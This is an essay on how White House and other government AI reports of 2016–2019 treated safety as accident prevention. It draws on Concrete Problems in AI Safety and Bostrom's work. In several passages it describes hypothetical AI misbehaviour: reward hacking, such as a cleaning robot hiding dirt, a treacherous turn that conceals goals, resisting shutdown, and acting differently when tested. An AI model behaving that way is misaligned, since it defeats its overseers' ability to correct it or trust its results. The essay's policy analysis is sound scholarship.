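# AI Safety as Accident Prevention in Government Reports, 2016 to 2019

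## What an AI accident is, and which official documents took it up

Between 2016 and 2019 governments wrote their first general documents on artificial intelligence (AI). They came from the White House, committees of the British Parliament, China's State Council, the US Department of Defense, an expert group of the European Commission, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Most of the drafters treated safety roughly as an aviation authority does. In this accident framing of AI safety, a system may behave in a way nobody intended and hurt someone, and engineers should prevent this by testing, checking designs against specifications and making sure a person can step in.

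In the same years, researchers and philosophers were debating whether future AI systems might become far more capable than people, pursue goals their makers never intended, and be impossible to stop. How much of this larger danger the official documents covered depends partly on what the word "accident" includes.

### The definition of June 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that poor design may cause in a real-world AI system. This definition excludes harm that someone intended, such as when a system does what a criminal asks, and behaviour that is odd but harmless.

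The causes they had in mind arise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data or experience. A designer gives such a system an objective function, a formula that scores its results, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, where the system learns by trial and error, researchers call the score a reward. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or know the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often. Even with the right objective, the system may act badly because it learned from too little data or the wrong data.

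### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues divided these failures into five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Negative side effects come from an objective that covers only the task. Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. If going through the vase is quicker, the robot will probably knock it over. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible harm. A general penalty for changing the room would not need a list, but it is surprisingly hard to write. If the penalty grows with the distance between the room's present state and its starting state, the robot has a reason to resist every change, including changes that people make. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would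 have looked had the robot stayed passive. But passivity is also hard to define, because a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely just stop.

Reward hacking means scoring well on an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. If designers reward the robot for using bleach because good cleaning uses a lot of it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Real systems had already done similar things. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

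The problem of scalable oversight arises because careful evaluation takes too long to do often. The cleaning robot's owner wants an office that would still please her after a few hours of close inspection, but she cannot inspect it for hours after every training run. So the robot learns from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which are easier to satisfy without doing the job. It should throw away a sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed an experiment in which a system receives its reward in only a random 10% of episodes, to see whether it can learn nearly as quickly as it would with a reward in every episode.

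Safe exploration is the problem of preventing accidents while a system learns. A robot has to try things to learn, and it can try different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers who train robot helicopters can add a rule that makes the machine climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when there are few possible disasters and the engineers know them all beforehand, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

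Distributional shift, finally, is a change between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. A robot that learned to clean on a factory floor may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash a pet with soap because it has never seen one before. In statistical terms, the training data come from a distribution *p*₀ and the data in use from a different one, *p*\*. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set two goals for the system, which were to often do well on *p*\* and to detect when it is doing badly. Speech recognition systems of the time met neither goal when trained on clean recordings, since they did poorly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their mistakes.

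In June 2016, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), Google's announcement of the paper, called these problems minor but said they would matter for future systems. Amodei and colleagues expected them to grow as systems used more reinforcement learning, worked in more complicated environments and, above all, became more autonomous. A program that only makes recommendations leaves the decision to a person, but a machine that controls an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct in time.

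### Misalignment and the argument of 2014 and 2015

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its makers or users did not intend. The robot that closes its eyes is a minor example. Under the 2016 definition, a wrong objective is one cause of accidents, so the accident framing does not exclude misalignment. Amodei and colleagues also touched on more serious forms. They pointed out that a system could have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who supplies its reward, and they mentioned research on keeping a system from blocking its own shutdown.

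"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not start from superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so tends to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

The best-known source of those scenarios was *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). It describes an AI that finds a way of reaching its final goal that its sponsor would hate. The AI may hide the idea while it is weak and act on it once nobody can resist, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. The wider argument rests on two premises. One is that a system's intelligence determines very little about its goals, and the other is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction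 of the argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, concludes that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of a superintelligence explosion. Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, but Brundage's review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, complained that mischaracterisations of its argument were still common.

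AI researchers responded more calmly. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico, and on 11 January it released an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported that the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them all three founders of DeepMind. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the research priorities. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Musk announced $10 million for research grants four days after the letter came out.

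*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's letter, calls for systems that are "robust and beneficial" and states that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter is mildly worded and does not mention superintelligence or extinction. The longer paper behind it, published under the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), covers those subjects and separates short-term from long-term research. So civil servants did not invent the habit of describing the larger danger in milder words or moving it to a separate chapter.

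Russell and colleagues listed verification, validity, security and control as short-term priorities for robust AI. Verification is about whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validity is about whether they built the right system. A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof can be correct and the system still harmful, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may misstate what people want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its container will dump the same dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. Engineers cannot prove that ψ is the right requirement, since nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. A system with the wrong objective can therefore still satisfy a government that asks only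 for verification.

The long-term half of the paper applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It discusses aligning a system's values with human ones. It also points out that a competent system, which selects whatever actions best complete its task, has a reason to avoid being switched off or repurposed. A system that doesn't do this is called "corrigible". The paper argues that even a small but non-negligible chance of building such machines justifies some research, as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance, but it does not claim that they are near.

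The comparison with the cleaning robot shows that an accident framing can leave out scale, agency and loss of control. The word "accident" suggests a car crash rather than a threat to humanity. A drafter may also describe a malfunction where the researchers described a machine competently pursuing the wrong goal. Leaving out loss of control is probably the most serious omission, because ordinary accident prevention relies on repetition. Something fails, engineers find out why, and they improve the next version. Amodei and colleagues noted that developers could often correct the hacks of relatively simple systems this way. The method fails if the system conceals the fault or resists correction.

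Research on AI systems with wrong objectives is useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. Amodei and colleagues argued that empirical work on existing systems would help against both short-term and long-term risks. They also thought it prudent to prepare for "larger accidents", though they found the likelihood of such accidents hard to gauge. The disagreement is over whether work on today's failures applies to systems that can oppose their overseers. Below, "long-term misalignment" means misalignment in systems capable enough to escape human control.

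### Misuse and structure

The definition excludes harm that people cause on purpose with AI. Amodei and colleagues called this abuse and left it to others, though it is more usually called misuse. By 2019 many analysts sorted all AI risk into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the legal and national security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that much of the risk fit neither category.

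They define accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risks as harms from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. Structural risks arise when a technology changes the incentives and competition around it, or when existing incentives shape the technology, and they require neither malice nor malfunction. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which on one disputed account pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. A modern counterpart would be AI that helps states find each other's hidden nuclear missiles. A state that feared losing its missiles would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if every system worked as designed.

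The category officials choose shapes the remedy. If they see misuse, they restrict access or punish offenders, and if they see an accident, they ask for better engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 to show how better engineering alone can miss the cause. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was still an accident, since nobody intended it, but the three categories are better understood as ways of looking at one chain of causes than as mutually exclusive types.

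People also disagree about whether calling something an accident means no one is to blame. In the discussion under an online post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligent harm between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. The 2016 definition fits Shah's usage because it defines accidents as the result of poor design.

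### What kind of document, and how much it binds

A statement about safety has more effect in some official documents than in others. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), from the White House's National Science and Technology Council, set objectives for federally funded research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related work the year before. Safety and security form the fourth of the plan's seven strategies. Including a problem in the plan can lead to grants for work on it, but does not require companies to do anything.

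The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the policy report released with the plan, has a wider subject and less direct effect than the plan. It surveys the field, adopts the five problems from *Concrete Problems*, and makes recommendations to federal agencies and others.

In Britain, a select committee of the House of Commons or the House of Lords takes evidence and publishes conclusions. The government customarily replies, but it is free to reject them. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote guidelines that companies could follow or ignore, and the text was the experts' own, not the Commission's. The OECD's principles of the same year are not legally binding either, but governments endorsed them and would find them awkward to disown. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy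 in weapon systems, in force throughout these years, sets requirements for the people who develop and field the weapons. "Control", which is a topic for study in a research plan, can therefore be a condition that a weapon has to meet in a directive.

### Four treatments of a risk

Drafters who come across a risk such as long-term misalignment can adopt it, translate it, defer it or leave it out. Adopting it means naming it in recognisable terms as something to work on. The 2016 research plan did this when it said that building "value alignment" into systems "remains an open research area", words that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI, 2022) later quoted and endorsed.

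Government reports keep part of the idea and put it in milder terms. In the executive summary of its policy report, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that practitioners strive "to avoid unintended behavior", a phrase that covers both a robot with the wrong goal and a robot with a loose wheel. This wording doesn't prove that anyone meant to soften the idea. There is stronger evidence of intent where the drafters had the sharper wording in front of them.

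Deferring a long-term risk means naming it but saying that it should not shape present policy. In the policy report, the council's Committee on Technology concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the safety of very advanced AI, reproduces the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The committee did not entirely dismiss the risk, since it still wanted research on longer-term capabilities.

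The same report has an example of omission. The safety passage of its executive summary leaves out the superintelligence question, which the committee discussed in the body. Omission is the hardest of the four treatments to interpret, because the drafters may have rejected the idea, thought it outside their remit, or run short of space. A single document can contain several treatments, so it is safer to classify passages than whole reports.

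## How machine learning safety terms entered the White House reports of 2016

In October 2016, the White House published a policy report that quoted a list of research problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper released four months earlier. The list reached the drafters mainly through a workshop in Pittsburgh, where the paper's first author spoke. A public request for comments probably reinforced it. The research plan released with the policy report also cites the paper, but the plan's account of what makes AI dangerous draws more on military work on autonomous systems.

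### The announcement and the first workshops

On 3 May 2016 the White House announced four public workshops and a new subcommittee on machine learning and AI. The subcommittee belonged to the National Science and Technology Council, through which the president's office coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired it. On 15 June the subcommittee asked another of the council's subcommittees to write a plan for federally funded research. The policy report lists five workshops rather than the four announced, from Seattle on 24 May to New York on 7 July. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

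Officials heard about unintended behaviour before "Concrete Problems" came out. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, covered the first two workshops for the Future of Life Institute. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni opened the first by arguing that there was ample time to deal with longer-term concerns and that people should work on matters like jobs and privacy. When an audience member questioned him, he added that as software grew more complex, "we will see more unexpected behavior". The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos pointed out that learning systems often fail in ways that people do not. Many speakers wondered how to deal with a system that does not behave as intended. The general idea was therefore in circulation by May, and the paper added names and examples in June.

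### Pittsburgh, 27 and 28 June

Carnegie Mellon University and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held the workshop on safety. The announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), attributes to many technical leaders the belief that the main limit on using AI was people's confidence in its safety. It gives the example of an autonomous vehicle driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The organisers wanted AI researchers to work with the "assurance community", the engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. CPS-VO's *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*, sent to researchers on computer-controlled physical systems, gave a similar reason for choosing the topic. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can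 Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, wrote on the university's behalf that AI would benefit people only to the extent that they trusted it.

In October the policy report's section on safety opened with much the same point. It said AI experts at the workshops had called concern about safety and control one of the main factors limiting the use of AI. The experts may well have said so, but the organisers had published the claim before any of them spoke, so it is weak evidence of what the discussion produced. It is better evidence that officials cared about safety because they saw it as a condition for getting AI into use. On that view the urgent problems are the ones that delay products, which excludes dangers from systems that are decades away.

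The policy report also treats two meetings as one. It places Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, at the public workshop, which it dates to 28 June. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), a programme of the talks, lists him a day earlier, at a smaller technical meeting that the university ran itself. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also spoke there, as did Felten, one of the officials in charge of the policy report. Felten therefore probably heard about the five problems directly from Amodei.

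Jason Matheny and John Launchbury, who both served on the task force that wrote the research plan, spoke at the public workshop in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Matheny, the task force's co-chair, ran IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. Launchbury worked at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

"Concrete Problems" suited this audience because officials could take up its list of problems without taking a position on superintelligence. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) gave her impression of the White House events. She said that researchers kept insisting the talks should cover only short-term issues, and then described work on control, transparency and bias, which she thought would matter for advanced AI too. Her employer wanted more attention to long-term risk, so she had a reason to notice the overlap. Amodei told her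 that he found the writing of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought-provoking but wanted to stick for now, as the paper did, to the kinds of system that people were already building.

### What the respondents asked for

OSTP's request for information asked the public to comment on the subjects of the workshops. It closed on 22 July with 161 responses, which the government published on 6 September, about five weeks before the two reports. MIRI selected passages on safety and long-term outcomes from the responses. The selection shows what organisations with an interest in the subject asked for, but not how common their views were among the 161 responses.

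X, the company formerly called Google X, endorsed all five problems as "the right technical challenges for innovators to keep in mind". The endorsement was hardly independent, since several of the paper's authors worked at Google. X also treated the list as a guide to better and safer products, which changed the meaning of scalable oversight. X described it as "creating systems that are independent enough not to need constant supervision". This presents a lack of supervision as a product feature, while the paper treats it as a source of danger.

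The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, proposed four research topics that it called "shovel ready". Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also on the paper's list. The other two were interruptibility and value learning. Interruptibility, which is close to corrigibility, means that people can halt even a very capable system in an emergency because it has no incentive to resist. Value learning means working out what users want without asking them directly, even when they aren't perfectly rational. The institute recommended all four as ways of addressing "long term concerns". In the same month, X recommended some of the same research to companies that wanted safer products, so using the terms doesn't commit anyone to a view about how far off the danger is.

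The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the researchers' professional body, called for government research funding and for the creation of "a discipline of AI Safety Engineering". It argued that the new discipline could learn from safety engineers in other fields because loss of control of an AI system is "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". AAAI also suggested that the government consider whether some settings needed limits on the speed and scale of AI decisions, so that people could still exercise control. AI can make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor, as had already happened in high-speed financial trading.

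It is hard to prove that any of these responses supplied the wording of the policy report. The drafters cited individual responses where they used them, as in a footnote on autonomous weapons that cites comments from DeepMind and Human Rights Watch. The footnotes to the section on safety cite no responses, and the text credits the Pittsburgh workshop for both the five problems and the theme of safety engineering. X's letter probably confirmed a choice that the drafters had already made. AAAI's response is a more likely source, because the policy report uses its term and repeats its argument in similar words. But Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, spoke in Pittsburgh, so the drafters may have taken the argument from the workshop too. The term was also older than both the workshop and AAAI's response. The research plan cites a 2013 chapter by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with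 "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in its title.

### "Safety and Control"

The policy report's "Safety and Control" section runs to about two pages. Near the beginning, the National Science and Technology Council makes its strictest statement about safety in the report, that if practitioners cannot reach "justified confidence" that a system is safe and controllable, it "cannot and should not be deployed". The workshop's organisers had written only of confidence. The added word matters because a company can win people's confidence with advertising, while justification needs evidence. The statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. However, the drafters didn't name anyone to judge the evidence, and no recommendation turns the statement into a rule.

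They then described the main technical challenge as moving from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world" outside. In a laboratory, the designers decide what the system will meet. A delivery robot might learn in a corridor where they have placed every obstacle, but on a street it will meet things they didn't think of. The drafters called coping with these "adapting gracefully to unforeseen situations" and considered it necessary for safe operation.

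The drafters' description is close to distributional shift, but it leaves out part of what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" wanted, which was for a system to notice when it was in a situation it couldn't handle. A robot that stops and calls for help hasn't adapted very gracefully, but it may be safer. The drafters do include this point in their quotation from the paper, which says the robot should recognise an unfamiliar environment.

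The open world also explains only some of the five problems. A cleaning robot that disables its vision so that it won't see any mess could do so even in a laboratory where nothing unforeseen happens, because the fault is in its reward. More varied training and more road tests can help a system handle unforeseen conditions, but they don't correct a wrong objective.

The drafters quoted the paper's summary of all five problems accurately and at length, including the vase, the hidden messes and the wet mop, and introduced the problems as "practical problems" in making a robot effective and safe. They left out the explanation of how the five were related. Amodei told Conn in the interview that he sorted the problems by whether things went wrong in the objective, the checking or the learning. Without that explanation, the problems look like a collection of things that a clumsy robot might do.

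The summary that follows in the policy report encourages this reading. It said that a system might be superhuman at detecting dirt and still not know to keep a wet mop away from an electrical outlet. It described the overall problem as how to "give intelligent machines common sense" and added that researchers were making slow progress.

Officials are not solely to blame for the phrase "common sense." Amodei used it in the same interview to explain negative side effects. He said that a person driving the children to school knows she mustn't run anyone over, even if nobody tells her, and that the machines of the time had no such common sense. Baum compared them to the genie who grants exactly what you ask for. The phrase works well for the vase and the electrical outlet, since the robot lacks knowledge that any adult has.

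A lack of common sense is a poor explanation for reward hacking, as Amodei's own comparison shows. He likened a robot that hides the mess to a dishonest cleaner who shoves everything into a closet where the owner won't look. The cleaner has plenty of common sense and knows exactly what the owner wants, but hides the mess because it is easier and pays the same. Similarly, a machine that better understands human wishes won't necessarily act on them. That possibility is central to the worry about long-term misalignment, and describing the problem as a lack of common sense leaves it out.

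"Safety and Control" also does not discuss interruptibility. It describes systems that must be "controllable" but does not mention that a system might have an incentive to avoid control.

### Testing, fairness and the photo captions

The policy report gives its most practical advice on unintended outcomes under the heading of fairness, just before "Safety and Control". Moore had argued in Pittsburgh that extensive testing was the most effective precaution available because AI algorithms are opaque. In his view, developers should make a long list of possible bad outcomes and build many specialised tests to rule each one out.

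To show what happens without such tests, the drafters described a photo-captioning model that had labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The developers had tested the model, and it was accurate on a high percentage of all photos. But an overall percentage counts every mistake equally, so this caption counted no more than labelling a cat as a dog. The model had no concept of race or of the history that made the mistake so offensive. The drafters thought closer testing of how the model labelled human faces might have caught the mistake, if people who could recognise an unacceptable result had looked at some of the output.

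The drafters didn't name the company, but Amodei did. He told Conn that the failure of Google's photo system had reinforced his interest in safety while he worked there, and he attributed the failure to a combination of the classifier and its training data. Amodei treated the incident as a reason to study accidents, while the White House used it as an example of unfairness.

The National Science and Technology Council considered fairness and safety related "at a technical level". In both, practitioners try to avoid unintended consequences and to gather evidence that unintended failures are unlikely. The council disputed the common belief that an algorithm is biased only if its developers are. It used a counterexample from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who imagined a model that detects false names. Invented names are often fanciful, so the model learns that a first name that occurs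 only once in the data is more likely to be false. This rule works across the whole population, but a small ethnic group with its own set of first names will have more names that occur only once, so the model will wrongly reject more of its members. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the data represents the population accurately.

Hardt's model counts as an accident under the 2016 definition, so grouping fairness with safety was sound. It also gave officials cases that had already happened to real people, unlike the cleaning robot example. The grouping doesn't always fit, because the body of the policy report also mentions preventing *intentional* discrimination, which would be misuse rather than an accident. The executive summary omits this. Fairness also fared better than safety in the recommendations. Recommendation 16 asks federal agencies that use AI for consequential decisions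 about individuals to take extra care over fairness, based on verification and validation. Recommendation 17 asks agencies to review the terms of their funding to state and local governments for such systems. Both recommendations address agencies that the president could instruct.

Moore's method of listing bad outcomes and testing for them protects only against outcomes that somebody has imagined. MIRI's response to the White House, written by Andrew Critch, helps to explain this limit. Critch asked for more of what computer security experts call a security mindset. To know that a system is secure, you have to search creatively for ways it might fail, and security teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. He thought machine learning researchers were too used to building something and seeing what happened. Moore's list is a step toward what Critch wanted, because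 writing it requires people to imagine bad outcomes. But Critch had in mind machines that find clever ways around the constraints people set, and the list is most likely to miss those outcomes. Moore himself claimed only that testing was the most effective method available at the time.

### Safety engineering and Recommendation 19

The second half of "Safety and Control" turns from robots to aircraft, power plants, bridges and vehicles. It says that people who build these can teach AI practitioners about verification and validation, how to manage and explain risk, and how to build a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, an aircraft's makers might claim that it can land with one engine out, and attach the calculations and flight tests that support the claim. Safety cases suit the earlier demand for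 justified confidence because an outsider can examine the argument and find any weak step.

The drafters admitted that machine learning was not ready for this. They wrote that its practice could be "as much art as science" and relied partly on intuition. They placed it in a history of engineering taken from Mary Shaw's 1990 article on software. A field begins as a craft, with talented amateurs who work by intuition. It then becomes commercial, with skilled practitioners and rules of thumb, and eventually matures, with established theory and educated professionals. Mature fields are more successful at building reliable and safe things, so the drafters wanted AI to become one.

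Recommendation 19 is therefore that AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies should work together "to continue progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering". AAAI had asked for much more. The recommendation provides no funding, assigns no work to any federal agency, and omits AAAI's suggestion about limits on speed and scale. "Continue progress" also implies that the field already existed, whereas AAAI had asked for someone to create it.

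The drafters recorded how AI systems resemble bridges and aircraft, but not how they may differ. AAAI thought that losing control of an AI system was like losing control of any other autonomous machine, which was reasonable for most systems of 2016. An autopilot that misreads a sensor and a driving system that misreads a road sign call for similar precautions. But the Future of Humanity Institute had just told the same officials that a learning algorithm may have an incentive to resist interruption if being interrupted would reduce its reward. Aircraft have no such incentive. Engineers also test a bridge on the assumption that it won't behave differently because they are watching. If an AI system could learn to do that, the evidence in its safety case would be much weaker, and experience with bridges wouldn't help engineers address the problem.

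### Strategy 4 of the research plan

The National Science and Technology Council's research plan is dated 13 October 2016, one day after the policy report. Its fourth strategy, on safety and security, begins with a condition like the policy report's, that before an AI system goes into widespread use, people need assurance that it will operate safely and in a controlled manner. The strategy then lists four sources of danger.

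Complex and uncertain environments can put a system into more states than anyone can test, including conditions its designers never considered. The task force used the term "emergent behaviour" for what happens when a system keeps learning after it goes into use, so that its behaviour depends on periods of learning that nobody supervised. Goal misspecification occurs when the goals in the program differ from those the programmer intended, because human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions. Human-machine interactions are a danger because people respond to a system in different ways, which can affect its safety.

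A footnote to the sentence that introduces these four dangers cites *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a presentation on the Defense Department's autonomous systems research given at a defence industry conference in March 2015. Bornstein led the group that coordinated this research, and the president's budget that year included $149 million for it. One slide lists four "hard problems" in testing autonomous systems: state-space explosion, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour and the human-machine system.

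The two lists are very similar. State-space explosion is the rapid growth in the number of situations a system can be in, until they "cannot be exhaustively searched, examined, or tested". The task force combined this with Bornstein's unpredictable environments to form its first danger, and kept his wording almost intact, describing states that "cannot be exhaustively examined or tested". It changed the content of his item on human-machine interaction more than the heading. Bornstein wrote about how an operator and a machine hand control back and forth, while the task force wrote about variation in how people respond. The task force gave this item its own footnote, which cites a 2013 article on myths about autonomous systems.

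Bornstein used "emergent behaviour" for what happens when several systems interact and produce consequences that nobody foresaw. The task force kept the term but applied it to a single system that keeps learning. This brought the idea closer to machine learning, although Bornstein had separately listed the safety of systems that "learn and alter behavior over time" as a gap in the department's research. The new meaning also left out the interaction between systems, which the Pittsburgh organisers had mentioned as a challenge in its own right.

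Goal misspecification has no counterpart on his slide. The Defense Department's testers asked whether a machine would do its task in conditions they hadn't tried, and assumed they had stated the task correctly. The new item most likely came from AI safety research. The report's next sentence calls for more investment in AI safety, and its footnote cites "Concrete Problems", Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's paper on research priorities, an article by Dietterich and Horvitz on concerns about AI, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence. Amodei, Dietterich and Horvitz had all spoken in Pittsburgh. The item's origin isn't certain, though, because it has no footnote of its own and software engineers had known for decades that a program can meet its specification and still disappoint its user.

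By this count, three of the four dangers came from the testing of autonomous systems and one from AI safety research. Even that may overstate the research's influence, because the plan describes the fourth danger in terms of an older kind of programming, in which a person makes a mistake when translating goals into instructions. A machine learning system also searches for ways to raise its score, including ways its designer would never have thought of. This search makes small mistakes dangerous, but the plan does not mention it.

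For the near term, the task force asked for systems that can explain their results, work on users' trust, better verification and validation, and security against attack. None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" is about explanation. Under verification, the task force wanted systems that could detect, diagnose and repair their own malfunctions. Its main example was a NASA program from 2003 that watches for anomalies, which NASA had used on the space shuttle and the space station. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 on a trial in which such software predicted failures in a transport plane's air valve, and almost immediately got back ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. Anomaly detection works well for finding a worn valve, but it would miss a robot that keeps collecting reward for hiding dirt, because the robot is working normally towards the wrong goal.

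Validation is the closest thing to a remedy for goal misspecification, because it checks a system against the user's operational needs as well as its formal specification. It could catch the robot that hides dirt, provided the validator checks where the dirt went. The plan puts more specific research on the problem, such as getting a system to infer what its users want, in a separate paragraph on long-term safety. It therefore lists goal misspecification as a danger of present systems but treats most of the research on it as a long-term concern. Some of the remaining research falls under the third strategy, on law and ethics, which quotes the Future of Life Institute's letter on the need to decide what good behaviour means in each application.

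Several members of the task force came from DARPA, the National Security Agency and the office of the Secretary of Defense, which may be why the plan borrowed from a defence presentation. This was sensible, since the military had spent years trying to test machines that act on their own. But the plan did not set research agendas for individual agencies, so an agency could satisfy the fourth strategy with work on complex environments, explanation and monitoring, without funding any research on objectives.

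The table compares the researchers' terms with the words that the two documents used.

| Research term | Official wording in 2016 | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five problems of "Concrete Problems" | Quoted in the policy report, then summed up as a lack of "common sense" | The names and the robot examples | The explanation by wrong objectives, costly checks and learning |
| Distributional shift | The move from "closed world" to "open world" | The danger of unfamiliar conditions | In the drafters' own summary, the need for a system to notice that it is doing badly |
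| Wrong objective function | "Goal misspecification" in the research plan | The gap between intended and programmed goals | The system's search for ways to raise its score |
| Interruptibility | "Controllable" in the policy report; "recoverable" in the research plan, meaning that users can take back control | The user's ability to take control | The system's possible incentive to resist |
| AI safety engineering, as AAAI proposed it | "A mature field of AI safety engineering" in Recommendation 19 | The term and the lessons from other engineers | The request for funding and the suggested limits on speed and scale |

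## Why the White House report set superintelligence aside

The White House policy report discusses superintelligence in its introduction, 24 pages before the section on safety and control. The discussion is part of a survey of what AI could do in 2016 and immediately follows the definition of general AI, a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. In four paragraphs, the report concludes that superintelligence should have little effect on what the government did. It gives reasons for this conclusion, so readers can judge whether it was sound.

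### The argument

The National Science and Technology Council began with the prediction that a sufficiently intelligent AI could design a better AI, which could design a better one still, so that machines quickly became far more intelligent than people. In a footnote, the council called such an explosion far from certain and suggested that machine intelligence might keep growing gradually even after it passed the human level. In the "dystopian vision" of the process, nobody can understand or control the machines, and people are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council noted that science fiction had long told this story and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It contrasted this vision with a more positive view, which it attributed to many researchers, of intelligent systems as helpers and teammates that people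 design to operate safely and ethically.

This account leaves out researchers' reasons for expecting trouble. It omits both premises of Bostrom's case, about a machine's goals and its reasons to stay switched on, so a reader learns that machines might escape control but not why they would then do harm. The positive view also doesn't address whether anyone would know how to build systems that operate safely. Everyone in the debate wanted such systems, and the disagreement was about whether people would know how to build them.

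The council's Committee on Technology then gave its assessment. With the timing added from the previous page, the argument goes like this:

1. General AI will not arrive for at least decades.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for the long-term risks is to attack the milder ones that already exist, while investing in some research on longer-term capabilities.
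4. So the fears "should have little impact on current policy".

The committee hedged most of this. It wrote "almost exactly" and "little", and conceded at the end that prudence called for "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, as long as the concern was not "the main driver of public policy for AI". The committee wouldn't have needed these hedges if it had thought the danger was imaginary.

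### How far away general AI was

The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts on when machines would reach human-level intelligence. In the cover letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote more specifically that machines were "very unlikely" to show broad, human-level intelligence "in the next 20 years", or before October 2036.

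The White House report set superintelligence aside mainly because of the gap between general AI and narrow AI, which works only on particular kinds of task. IBM's Watson had beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go. But the National Science and Technology Council pointed out in its research plan that engineers would have to rebuild much of either system before it could do a wider range of things. The White House report added that decades of attempts to expand narrow systems into general ones had made little headway. Progress in AI had also been slower than some experts expected. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

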